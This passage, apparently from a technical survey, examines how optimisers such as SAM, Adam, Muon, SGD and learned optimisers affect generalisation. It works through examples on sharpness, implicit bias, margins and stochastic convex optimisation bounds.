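Here ε is a small change to the weights and ρ is the maximum size of that change. The inner maximum equals L(w) plus the most the loss can rise within that limit, so the objective adds sharpness to the training loss. The motivation was a theorem that bounds the population loss by this worst-case training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights.

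Suppose the loss near each of two solutions is a·w²/2, with a = 1 for the first and a = 100 for the second, and ρ = 0.1. Both have zero training loss at w = 0. The SAM objective, which is the worst loss within ρ of the solution, is 1 × 0.1²/2 = 0.005 for the first and 100 × 0.1²/2 = 0.5 for the second. If we added 0.1 to the loss everywhere near the first solution, which is flatter, its training loss would be 0.1 and its SAM objective would be 0.105, still well below 0.5. Minimising the SAM objective can therefore lead to a solution with a higher training loss.

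Finding the exact worst point at every step would be too expensive, so SAM estimates it with one extra gradient:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w on a batch of examples.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ε̂, where ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute a second gradient there, on the same batch.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

Any base optimiser, such as SGD or Adam, can carry out the last step.

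The two bowls also show how this rule affects training. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and w starts at 0.01. In the sharp bowl, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM computes its second gradient at 0.11, where it is 11, and moves w to −0.10. On the next step, the second gradient is −20, computed at −0.20, and w moves to 0.10. From then on, w alternates between −0.10 and 0.10, and the training loss stays at 0.5. In the flat bowl, the same rule brings w to within about 0.001 of the minimum. A smaller step size shrinks these cycles.

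*Beyond Single-Model Views for Deep Learning* (Inan, Liu and Shehu, 2024) cites a proof that SAM ends in a cycle of this kind on convex quadratic losses from most random starting points. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) makes a related claim about SAM in practical use.

SAM needs two gradients per step, so Foret and colleagues let the networks without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs and reported the better of the normal and doubled runs. SAM lowered test error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With basic data augmentation and 200 epochs of SAM, a Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 fell from 18.8 to 16.5 per cent. The error of a network that already had heavy regularisation and augmentation fell less, from 10.6 to 10.3 per cent. Extending ResNet-101's training on ImageNet from 200 to 400 epochs raised the error from 20.9 to 22.3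 per cent without SAM, but lowered it from 19.4 to 19.0 per cent with SAM.

These tables give only test error, so the benchmark results are not matched-loss comparisons. Foret and colleagues plotted training error in one experiment, but at the perturbed weights, w + ε̂, instead of at w. The doubled epochs make it unlikely that SGD had higher test error because it had too little time to fit the data.

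Foret and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels is more suggestive. They randomly changed 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels, and accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 68.8 per cent with SGD and 93.4 per cent with SAM. A network can reach a very low training loss on such data only by learning the wrong labels, so the SAM network probably had the higher training loss, although the published accuracies do not establish this.

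### Whether SAM is an optimiser or a changed objective

SAM is an optimiser in the sense used here, but it also has an explicit objective, and its gain may come from that objective and have little to do with how SAM minimises it. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, describe a version with an ordinary penalty:

minimise L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖

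For small ρ, SAM's gradient is approximately that of the training loss plus a penalty, ρ times the norm of the loss gradient. Any solver could in principle minimise this sum, and Singh and colleagues describe the penalty version as competitive with SAM but less robust. If the penalty accounts for SAM's gain, SAM is a form of explicit regularisation. The gain would still show that minimising training loss alone can miss better solutions, but not that finding them requires SAM.

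The two versions differ, however. In the example with two bowls, the worst-case losses at the minima are 0.005 and 0.5, but the penalty is zero at both because the gradient is zero there. The penalty distinguishes the bowls only away from their minima. At w = 0.01, it is 0.001 in the flat bowl and 0.1 in the sharp one.

Some of the original experiments also fit poorly with the view that SAM works only by minimising its objective. The two-gradient update leaves out part of the objective's true gradient, and when Foret and colleagues restored it, test error rose. When they searched for the worst nearby point with five uphill steps instead of one, they found points with higher loss, but test error on CIFAR-10 remained at 2.77 per cent. If SAM helped only by lowering the worst-case loss, these better approximations should have reduced test error. Each test used only one kind of network on small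 images, so the results are not conclusive.

A third finding is easier to reconcile with a changed objective. SAM generalised better when Foret and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each small group of examples than when they used one perturbation for a larger group. Using separate perturbations is equivalent to minimising the sum of the groups' worst-case losses, which is a different objective. A sharpness penalty could therefore still explain the better generalisation, but with a different measure of sharpness from the one in the theorem.

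Whether SAM's gain counts as an effect of optimisation thus depends on the claim being tested. SAM is an example of an optimiser improving generalisation without lowering training loss, provided that the training losses are compared without penalties. It is a poor example for the stronger claim that no penalty could replace the optimiser, because its designers began with something close to a penalty. SWA is harder to describe as a changed objective, since SGD keeps minimising the same loss and the averaging happens outside its updates. One could call SWA post-processing for the same reason, but the averages are useful only because SGD's step size keeps the weights moving around a good region.

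### Optimisers trained on validation loss

SAM and Entropy-SGD favour a kind of solution that their designers chose in advance. In a learned optimiser, training determines this preference. The optimiser is usually a small neural network that receives information such as a weight's current value and recent gradients, and outputs the change to make to that weight. Researchers train it by using it to train many other networks and adjusting it according to how well they do, a process called meta-training. The aim can be to lower those networks' loss on either their training data or validation data.

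Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the two targets in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018). Their optimiser had one hidden layer of 32 units and about a thousand parameters. They meta-trained it on small convolutional networks that each learned to classify images from ten ImageNet classes over up to 10,000 steps. They then tested it on classes that were not used in meta-training.

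Metz and colleagues meta-trained one version of their optimiser on training loss and another on validation loss. The first brought new networks towards zero training loss faster than the standard optimisers, but those networks had poor test loss. The second gave a lower test loss than Adam, even after the researchers had tried more than 2,000 combinations of Adam's settings, including decay schedules and weight penalties. It also generalised better than the first on handwritten digits, with a deeper network than any in its meta-training.

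This is a well-controlled test of the effect of changing the optimiser's objective, because its form and the tasks stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about generalisation at equal training loss. The first version may have predicted worse because it kept fitting for too long, and stopping early might have narrowed the difference. Meta-training on validation loss also gives the optimiser information that Adam lacks about what has helped other networks predict held-out images.

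What such an optimiser does differently is easier to see in a later and larger experiment. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, meta-trained an optimiser for validation loss on about 6,000 tasks. They then applied it to a loss with only two weights:

f(x, y) = (x − y)²/2

Every point with x = y has a loss of zero. Adam moves to the nearest such point, so from (3, 1) it ends at about (2, 2). The learned optimiser also moves to the line x = y, but then continues along it towards (0, 0). It behaves as if the loss included a penalty on the size of the weights, although the loss has no such term.

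In this small example, the optimiser changes the solution while the training loss stays at zero, which is a clear case of implicit regularisation. The behaviour resembles the effect of a familiar explicit penalty, so it does not show that such an optimiser can do anything a penalty could not. When training neural networks, this optimiser also has the advantage of receiving the current validation loss as an input.

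*Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (2020) is a theoretical analysis of learning only the step size. In linear regression with noisy data and fewer examples than weights, choosing the step size by training loss can give much worse predictions than choosing it by validation loss, even when both methods use the same total number of examples.

Work on learned optimisers has nevertheless mostly aimed at speed. *VeLO* (2022), a much larger learned optimiser, was meta-trained to minimise training loss at the end of the run. *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023) also focuses on fast convergence, but reports good test loss after meta-training on validation loss.

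### Recent results on cost and large models

SAM's success on images has not carried over directly to language-model pretraining. When Singh and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web text, SAM's validation results were typically worse than AdamW's throughout training, even though each SAM step took about twice as much computation.

Singh and colleagues traced the failure to two ways of reducing sharpness. One is to change the function so that its outputs respond more smoothly to changes in the weights. The other is to make the network more confident. For a choice between two answers, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to one answer. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, whether or not that answer is right, so a network can become less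 sharp by becoming overconfident. The two ways contributed about equally for most of training on images, while increased confidence dominated on text.

Their alternative, Functional-SAM, uses the perturbed weights only to compute how the outputs depend on the weights, and measures the errors in those outputs at the original weights. This removes most of the confidence route. With the perturbation scaled as in Adam, it had better validation results than AdamW on models up to and beyond a billion parameters. However, both optimisers ran for the same number of steps, and AdamW could have taken about twice as many with the computation Functional-SAM used.

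SAM's extra computation is also an issue for smaller models. Inan and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on two image datasets and two datasets of emotions in text, then compared the groups of networks with statistical tests. SGD and variants with added noise did about as well as SAM while computing half as many gradients. This conflicts with SAM's large gains in the original benchmarks, so its advantage may depend on the network and the tuning. *Temperon* (2026) reports taking a third less time than using SAM throughout training, with the same quality.

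SAM has worked better in fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a narrower task. Singh and colleagues call fine-tuning the main exception to SAM's limited use in language processing, and note that it moves the weights only a short distance. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a variant that needs less computation on language models, including a three-billion-parameter Llama model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports gains when a language model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Pretraining with SAM may also have benefits that appear only after further training, according to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).

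Weight averaging takes much less computation, but it has little effect on final performance when the baseline is strong. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) added two forms of averaging to a well-tuned relative of AdamW on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. The best validation scores with averaging were equal to or slightly better than the baseline's. For example, validation loss for predicting clicks on advertisements fell from 0.1237 to 0.1235.

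The saving in time was larger. With averaging, the networks reached a target validation score in 78 per cent as many steps on average, and Ajroldi and colleagues estimate that the whole set of tasks would take about 15 per cent fewer GPU-hours. The averaged networks performed much like runs in which the step size decayed sooner, and their lead shrank towards the end of training, when the baseline's step size had become small. Unlike SWA, these methods averaged weights from a run whose step size was already decaying, so the small gains do not contradict the earlier results on CIFAR-100. The small gains suggest that averaging and step-size decay have much the same effect, although averaging could not fully replace the decay.

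## Linear models in which optimisers fit equally and predict differently

In most of the experiments so far, the optimisers may not have fitted the training data equally well. Linear models avoid this problem, because when they have more weights than examples, many choices of weights fit the data exactly. We can often work out mathematically which weights each optimiser reaches and how well they predict.

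### Two exact fits in least squares

Let the rows of a matrix X be the examples, y the vector of their labels, and Xw the model's predictions. The least-squares loss is ½‖Xw − y‖². Its gradient, Xᵀ(Xw − y), is a weighted sum of the examples. An optimiser that starts at w = 0 and only adds up gradients therefore stays in the span of the data, which means that w always has the form Xᵀα, with one coefficient in α per example. If no example is a combination of the others, exactly one such w fits the data:

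w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This is also the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Any other exact fit equals w + v for some v with Xv = 0. This v is perpendicular to every example, and therefore to w, so ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². Gradient descent, SGD and momentum all reach this minimum-norm fit.

Adaptive methods generally leave the span because they divide each entry of the gradient by a different number. Wilson and colleagues found a case where the solution these methods reach is easy to calculate. Let sign(·) replace each entry of a vector with +1, −1 or 0, according to whether the entry is positive, negative or zero. If X sign(Xᵀy) = cy for some number c, then AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, started at zero, all converge to a multiple of sign(Xᵀy).

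The proof is by induction. Suppose every w so far has the form λ sign(Xᵀy), as the first does with λ = 0. Then Xw = λcy, and the gradient is (λc − 1)Xᵀy. Every gradient so far is a multiple of Xᵀy, so the typical size of each entry is a multiple of that entry's size in Xᵀy. Dividing the gradient by these typical sizes leaves a multiple of sign(Xᵀy), so the next w has the same form.

Gradient descent and Adam can reach different solutions even with a single training example. If the example has features (2, 1) and label 1, gradient descent ends at the weights (0.4, 0.2) and Adam at (⅓, ⅓). Both solutions have zero training loss, but for a new example with features (0, 1), the first predicts 0.2 and the second 0.33.

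### A problem on which adaptive methods fail

Wilson and colleagues used this result to construct a classification problem with labels of +1 and −1. Each example has three kinds of feature:

- one feature equal to the label;
- two features that are always 1;
- features that are 1 for this example and 0 for every other, of which a positive example has one and a negative example has five.

Only the label feature helps to classify new examples. Suppose that the training set has six positive and four negative examples. By symmetry, the minimum-norm fit has one coefficient, α₊, for all the positive examples and another, α₋, for all the negative ones. The inner product of two different examples is 3 if they share a label and 1 if they do not. The inner product of an example with itself is 4 if it is positive and 8 if it is negative. Requiring outputs of +1 and −1 on the training examples then gives

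19α₊ + 4α₋ = 1
6α₊ + 17α₋ = −1

so α₊ = 21/299 and α₋ = −25/299. The weight on the label feature is 6α₊ − 4α₋ ≈ 0.756, and the weight on each constant feature is 6α₊ + 4α₋ ≈ 0.087. A new example's individual features never occurred in training, so their weights are still zero and only the three shared features count. The output is 0.756 + 2 × 0.087 ≈ +0.93 for a new positive example and −0.756 + 2 × 0.087 ≈ −0.58 for a new negative one. SGD classifies both correctly.

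For the adaptive methods, the entries of Xᵀy are 10 for the label feature, 2 for each constant feature and ±1 for each individual feature. With weights equal to the signs of these entries, a positive training example gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and a negative one gives −1 + 2 − 5 = −4. The condition holds with c = 4, so every non-zero weight is +¼ or −¼. The output is 0.25 + 0.5 = +0.75 for a new positive example and −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25 for a new negative one. AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam fit all ten training examples exactly, yet they classify every new example as positive. Their error rate equals the share of negative examples, which can be as close to one half as we like.

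The adaptive methods fail here because they discard the sizes of the gradients. At the first step, the gradient for the label feature is ten times as large as that for a feature found in only one example. SGD therefore moves the label feature's weight ten times as far as the other, while an adaptive method moves both equally far.

Each fit is the smallest by a different measure. SGD's weights have the smaller Euclidean norm (0.87, against 1.35 for the adaptive fit), while the adaptive fit has the smaller largest weight (0.25, against 0.76 for SGD). No exact fit can have a largest weight below 0.25, because the four non-zero features of a positive example must produce an output of 1. So the adaptive methods also find a solution that is simplest in one sense, but it predicts badly because that kind of simplicity does not suit these data.

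The data are chosen to satisfy the condition, which is why each negative example has five individual features. The proof also leaves out ε, the small constant in Adam's divisor. At its usual value, ε hardly matters here, because the gradients become comparable to it only when the fit is almost exact. With the very large ε that Choi and colleagues used, however, Adam would end close to the minimum-norm fit.

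### No optimiser predicts best on every problem

The ranking reverses on other data. Suppose the single training example again has features (2, 1), and that in new examples the two features vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The table adds natural gradient descent, which in linear regression multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Here it divides the gradient's first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. All three methods fit the training example exactly, and the table shows their expected squared errors on new examples.

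| True rule | Gradient descent | Adam | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is the first feature | 0.32 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Output is the sum of the features | 0.32 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Output is the second feature | 1.28 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Output is always 0, but the training label is wrongly 1 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Each method wins at least once. Training loss cannot tell us which one to use, because it is zero in every cell.

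Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, worked out the general pattern for gradient descent and natural gradient descent. A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before each step. Started at zero with a fixed P, the method converges to

w = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y

This is the exact fit that minimises wᵀP⁻¹w, so P determines which weights count as small. Amari and colleagues calculated the error of this fit on new data, in the limit where the numbers of weights and examples grow in proportion. They split this error into variance, which comes from noise in the labels, and bias, which remains even when the labels have no noise.

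Natural gradient descent has the lowest variance of any method in this class. Its variance is σ²/(d/n − 1), where d/n is the ratio of weights to examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. With twice as many weights as examples, fitting the noise therefore adds at least σ² to the error, whatever the preconditioner. A target that the linear model cannot represent has much the same effect as extra noise, so it also favours natural gradient descent.

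Which method has lower bias depends on the true weights. Gradient descent does when the weights are about equally large in all directions, and natural gradient descent does when they are concentrated in the directions in which the features vary least. The preconditioner with the lowest bias is built from the covariance of the true weights, which a practitioner does not know. When noise and bias both matter, a preconditioner between those of the two methods can generalise better than either.

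Amari and colleagues also tested the effect of label noise on small neural networks trained to reproduce another network's outputs on 1,024 images. They compared the optimisers once training error had fallen below 0.2 per cent of its starting value, which is close to a matched-loss comparison. As they added noise, predictions got worse with both optimisers, but faster with gradient descent.

This advantage of natural gradient descent depends on information outside the training set. The theory uses the true covariance of the features, and the experiments estimated the corresponding matrix for a network from up to 100,000 unlabelled images. If we estimate the covariance from the training examples alone, the weights stay in the span of the data and reach the same solution as gradient descent. The analysis also requires a fixed preconditioner, so it does not cover Adam, whose divisors change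 during training.

In *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020) report that adaptive methods had lower test error than gradient descent in some experiments and higher in others. They fitted 50 weights to random data. With 10 examples, AdaGrad's test error was 76.9 and gradient descent's was 81.6; with 40 examples, AdaGrad's was 19.6 and gradient descent's was 18.6. Training error was close to zero throughout. The differences are small, and the runs varied the starting weights but not the data, so another draw of the data might change which method did better.

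Shah and colleagues found a larger advantage for Adam on a variant of the constructed problem in which the label feature is ±1/32 instead of ±1. With ten training examples, Adam classified 91 per cent of new examples correctly and gradient descent 63 per cent. The exact fits do not explain this difference. With six positive and four negative training examples, the calculation above gives outputs of about +0.71 for gradient descent and between +0.64 and +0.68 for Adam on every new example, so both methods would classify them all as positive. The reported difference probably comes from some other detail of the runs.

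### Steepest descent and the margin

The logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy, never reaches zero, so no optimiser fits the data exactly. If the data are separable (some w classifies every training example correctly), the weights grow without limit as the loss approaches zero. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of w, so optimisers that approach different directions can predict different classes.

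The answer depends on how the optimiser measures the length of a step. Steepest descent under a norm takes the step that lowers the loss fastest, to a first approximation, among all steps of the same length in that norm. Different norms give different steps from the same gradient:

| Norm | Step when the gradient is −(2, 1) | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Along (2, 1) | Gradient descent |
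| Maximum norm (the largest entry) | Along (1, 1) | Sign descent and, approximately, Adam |
| Sum of the absolute entries | Along (1, 0) | Coordinate descent |
| Spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value) | For the matrix −diag(2, 1), along diag(1, 1) | Muon |

The margin of w is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training examples, divided by the norm of w. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) showed that, for linear models and under suitable step sizes, steepest descent approaches a direction with the largest possible margin in the norm that defines its steps. This is roughly because steps of total length D from zero produce weights with a norm of at most D. The loss is then about e raised to the power −D × margin, so the direction with the largest margin gives the lowest loss for that length.

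Gradient descent maximises the Euclidean margin. Wang, Meng and colleagues proved in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* that momentum does not change this. The classifier's distance from its final direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. For Adam without ε, *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that the classifier approaches the largest maximum-norm margin, and does so much faster. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proved the corresponding result for Muon and the spectral norm.

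### Small constants and long training

These theorems describe the limit of infinite training, where even a tiny ε matters. As the loss falls, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Wang and colleagues proved that Adam with a fixed ε converges towards the solution with the largest Euclidean margin, which seems to contradict the maximum-norm result.

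Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconciled the two results by calculating when each applies. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, Adam's steps start to resemble gradient descent's after a time that grows as the square of log(1/ε), when the classifier is still close to the best maximum-norm margin. Getting close to the best Euclidean margin takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. Cutting ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ roughly quadruples the first time but roughly squares the second. In experiments with ε as small as 10⁻¹¹, about 83 per cent of the gap between the two solutions remained after the steps had become strongly gradient-like. For ordinary training lengths, the result without ε is probably the better guide. Fan and Szepesvári add that the late move towards the Euclidean solution can improve or worsen prediction, depending on the data.

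Batch size can also affect which margin Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, reaches the Euclidean margin even without ε. Sign descent with momentum reaches the maximum-norm margin at any batch size.

Muon has a similar problem. The spectral result assumes that Muon equalises the singular values exactly, but in practice it divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, then applies a fixed number of approximate corrections, usually five. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that this version ends at the Euclidean margin, computed over all the entries of the matrix. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the update is nearly proportional to the gradient.

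Removing the constant does not restore the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues show this for a single example whose features form the matrix diag(2, 1). The two diagonal weights have a ratio of 2 at the Euclidean solution and 1 at the spectral one. With the usual five corrections and no constant, the ratio lies between 5/9 and 3/4, so the weaker feature gets the larger weight. Under suitable conditions, slowly increasing the number of corrections during training restores the spectral margin.

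### From linear models to networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin results beyond linear models. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number a multiplies its output by aᴸ for some fixed L. It is smooth, in their sense, if its output has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights. A network of squared ReLUs without bias terms is an example, but ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth. The theorems also assume that:

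- the steps are infinitely small, and the step size decays fast enough but not so fast that training stalls;
- the direction of the weights converges, with every training example on the correct side by a positive margin;
- Adam has no ε, and Muon equalises the singular values exactly.

Under these assumptions, Adam's direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin measured in the maximum norm. Muon's direction satisfies them for the margin measured in the largest spectral norm among the layers. This result is weaker than the one for linear models, because a point can satisfy the conditions without having the largest margin, even among nearby points.

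Gronich and Vardi tested the prediction by training small networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, until every optimiser reached a training loss of 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent had the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent the largest maximum-norm margins. The optimisers had therefore found different kinds of solution at equal training loss. Gronich and Vardi leave open when this can be used to improve generalisation.

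A larger margin does not guarantee better prediction. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe (2025) trained networks on random data labelled by a smaller, sparse network. They expected coordinate descent to predict best, because its margin favours solutions with few non-zero weights, and more of its runs did generalise well. But these were not always the runs with the largest margin of that kind. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent after the network had classified every training example correctly improved test accuracy only marginally, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. They concluded that the margin alone is unlikely to explain the large differences in test accuracy, and that early training, which the margin theorems do not describe, seems to play an important role.

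## Proofs that a worse fit can go with better prediction

In least squares, gradient descent and SGD reach the same minimum-norm fit, so only optimisers that rescale the gradient predict differently. In other convex problems even these two methods can predict unequally well, and the method that fits the training data less closely can be the better predictor. The proofs use a setting called stochastic convex optimisation, which has these assumptions:

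- The n training examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution.
- The loss on each example is convex in the weights w, and its gradient never has a length above some bound B.
- The weights stay inside a ball of fixed size. If a step leaves the ball, the optimiser moves to the nearest point inside it.

The loss may have kinks, where the gradient jumps, and there may be far more weights than examples.

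Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, explain why theorists chose stochastic convex optimisation as the setting. In many other settings, including general linear models, a sample large enough for learning also brings the training loss close to the population loss for all weights at once. Any method that fits well then predicts well, unless we assume data that happen to suit one optimiser. In stochastic convex optimisation, the choice of optimiser can affect prediction without such an assumption.

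### What one pass of SGD guarantees

Let F be the population loss, w* the weights in the ball with the lowest F, and D the distance from the starting point to w*. If SGD takes a step of size η along the gradient g of one example, then

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η g·(wₜ − w*) + η²B²

In a single pass every example is new to SGD, so g equals the gradient of F on average. Convexity then makes the average of g·(wₜ − w*) at least F(wₜ) − F(w*). Adding up the n inequalities cancels most of the distances, and the excess population loss, averaged over the steps, is at most

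D²/(2ηn) + ηB²/2

The best step size is η = D/(B√n), which gives a bound of DB/√n. The average of all the weight vectors SGD passes through does at least as well. With D = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, its expected population loss is within 0.01 of the best possible, however many parameters the model has.

The training loss does not appear in this argument. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that SGD can find a good predictor without computing that loss.

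### SGD can fit badly and still predict well

*Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) proves that SGD can reach a near-optimal population loss while its training loss stays high. The paper constructs a convex problem on which one pass of SGD over n training examples, with a step size of order 1/√n, has an expected population loss within order 1/√n of the best possible. The training loss, however, exceeds its minimum by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. It is also higher than the population loss, so the generalisation gap is negative.

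Each example in the construction is a long row of zeros and ones, mostly zeros. The main part of the loss is the length of w, counting only the weights at positions where the example has a one. A new example has so few ones that the population loss is close to zero everywhere in the ball. But there are so many positions that, at some of them, every example so far has a one and every later example has a zero. The rest of the loss records the runs of ones in spare weights, and at each step its gradient makes SGD move the weight at one such position by η. Later examples have zeros there, so their gradients never undo the move.

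With 10,000 examples and η = 0.01, SGD ends with about 10,000 weights of size 0.01, so the weight vector has length about 1. The hundredth example has ones at the roughly 9,900 positions that SGD chose after it, so its loss is about 0.01 × √9,900 ≈ 0.995. A new example has ones at almost none of these positions, so its loss is close to zero.

Leaving all the weights at zero would fit the training data perfectly here and predict just as well. The theorem therefore shows that a model can predict well without fitting the training data well, but it doesn't show that a better fit makes prediction worse. A small change to the optimiser also removes the effect. Koren and colleagues proved that if SGD samples the training examples with replacement, so that some recur and others never appear, n steps with suitable averaging give both a low training loss and a population loss within order 1/√n of the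 best.

### Close fits that predict badly

A simpler problem from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how a perfect fit can predict badly. Each example is a row of zeros and ones, now equally likely, and the loss is the sum of the squared weights at the positions of the ones. With ten training examples and 10,240 positions, we expect about ten positions where every training example has a zero. Setting the weight at one of those positions to 1 and all other weights to 0 gives zero training loss, but half of new examples have a one there, so the population loss is ½. Setting every weight to 0 also fits perfectly and has zero population loss.

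*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a problem in which every close fit to the training data can predict poorly. With probability at least one half, the training loss on n examples has a single minimiser, and every w whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has a population loss (the expected loss on new data) that exceeds the best possible by a constant independent of n. One pass of SGD still comes within order 1/√n of the best population loss on average, as it does on every problem in this setting. To predict well, an optimiser must therefore have a higher training loss than the minimiser, though perhaps only slightly higher, since n^(−3/2) is one millionth for 10,000 examples.

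Other methods besides SGD also succeed on such problems. Minimising the training loss plus an L2 penalty, with a coefficient of order 1/√n, gives the same rate, as does gradient descent with n² steps of size n^(−3/2). But gradient descent can predict badly if it continues until the number of steps times the step size reaches order n^(3/2), however small the steps are.

### Gradient descent and a second pass

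With the step size and number of steps that suit SGD, gradient descent can already predict badly. Amir and colleagues constructed a problem on which its excess population loss after T steps is at least of order

η√T + 1/(ηT)

up to a constant ceiling. With n steps of size 1/√n, the first term is 1. To bring both terms below ε, gradient descent needs at least about 1/ε⁴ steps, whereas SGD needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million steps against 10,000. Each step of gradient descent also uses all 10,000 examples.

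The construction again uses positions where every training example has a zero. A tiny term in the loss makes the first full-batch gradient, which depends on the whole training set, mark those positions. A second term then makes gradient descent move one marked weight by η at each step, which raises the loss on new examples but not on the training set. This cannot happen to SGD during its first pass, because its steps cannot depend on examples it has not yet used.

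A better fit by SGD cannot explain the difference. After n steps of size 1/√n, gradient descent's training loss is within order 1/√n of the minimum, so SGD's can be lower by at most that order. The loss is convex and both methods use plain gradients, so an optimiser can affect generalisation even without the many basins of a deep network or Adam's rescaling of gradients.

Gradient descent still needs about 1/ε⁴ steps after an L2 penalty is added, at least with the standard step sizes that Amir and colleagues analysed. The exact minimiser of the penalised loss predicts well, but gradient descent must get within order ε² of the minimum to guarantee a population loss within ε of the best. If it stops too soon, it can return a solution that predicts badly.

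SGD can lose its protection against overfitting once it reuses examples. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that a step size of order 1/√n, which is ideal for one pass, can leave the population loss a constant above the minimum after a second pass. In their construction, SGD stays at zero throughout the first pass while the loss is designed to store the examples in the weights. In the second pass, the gradients depend on this record and move SGD towards weights that fit the training set but predict badly. Reshuffling the examples between passes does not prevent this, but much smaller steps do. With steps of size n^(−3/2), their upper bound still gives a rate of 1/√n after n passes.

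The results need different numbers of weights:

| Method | Step size and number of steps | Weights in the construction | Excess training loss | Excess population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD (Koren and colleagues) | 1/√n, n steps | At least 2^(4n log n) | Constant | At most order 1/√n |
| Any method that fits closely enough (Burla and Livni) | Any | 6n | At most order n^(−3/2) | Constant |
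| Gradient descent (Amir and colleagues) | 1/√n, n steps | About n·2^(n+5) | At most order 1/√n | Constant |
| Two-pass SGD (Vansover-Hager and colleagues) | 1/√n, 2n steps | About 512n | Not covered | Constant |

Exponentially many weights are no longer necessary. Vansover-Hager and colleagues obtained benign underfitting with on the order of n log n weights, and they credit Livni with reducing the number for gradient descent to a multiple of n.

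### Why fewer steps can mean a smaller gap

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used algorithmic stability to prove a more reassuring result about repeated passes. A training method is uniformly stable with constant ε if replacing one training example changes the final model's expected loss on any example by at most ε.

Stability limits the generalisation gap. Suppose we replace a training example z with a new example z′ and train again. On average, the second model's loss on z′ equals the first model's loss on z, because each is a model's loss on an example it trained on. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on z′, which only the second model trained on. Their training sets differ in only one example, so this difference is at most ε.

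To find ε for SGD, run it twice from the same starting point, using the same order of examples and two training sets that differ in one example. At each step there are two possibilities:

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth (its gradient changes gradually) and the step is small enough, the step cannot increase the distance between the two sets of weights.
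2. With probability 1/n, the runs use different examples. Each moves by at most ηB, so the distance grows by at most 2ηB.

The expected distance thus grows by at most 2ηB/n per step. Over T steps it reaches at most 2ηBT/n, and the loss changes by at most B per unit of distance, so

generalisation gap ≤ 2B²ηT/n

With B = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten. Averaging the weights over the run halves these limits. If two runs of SGD reach the same training loss with steps of the same size, the run that took fewer steps has a smaller upper limit on its population loss.

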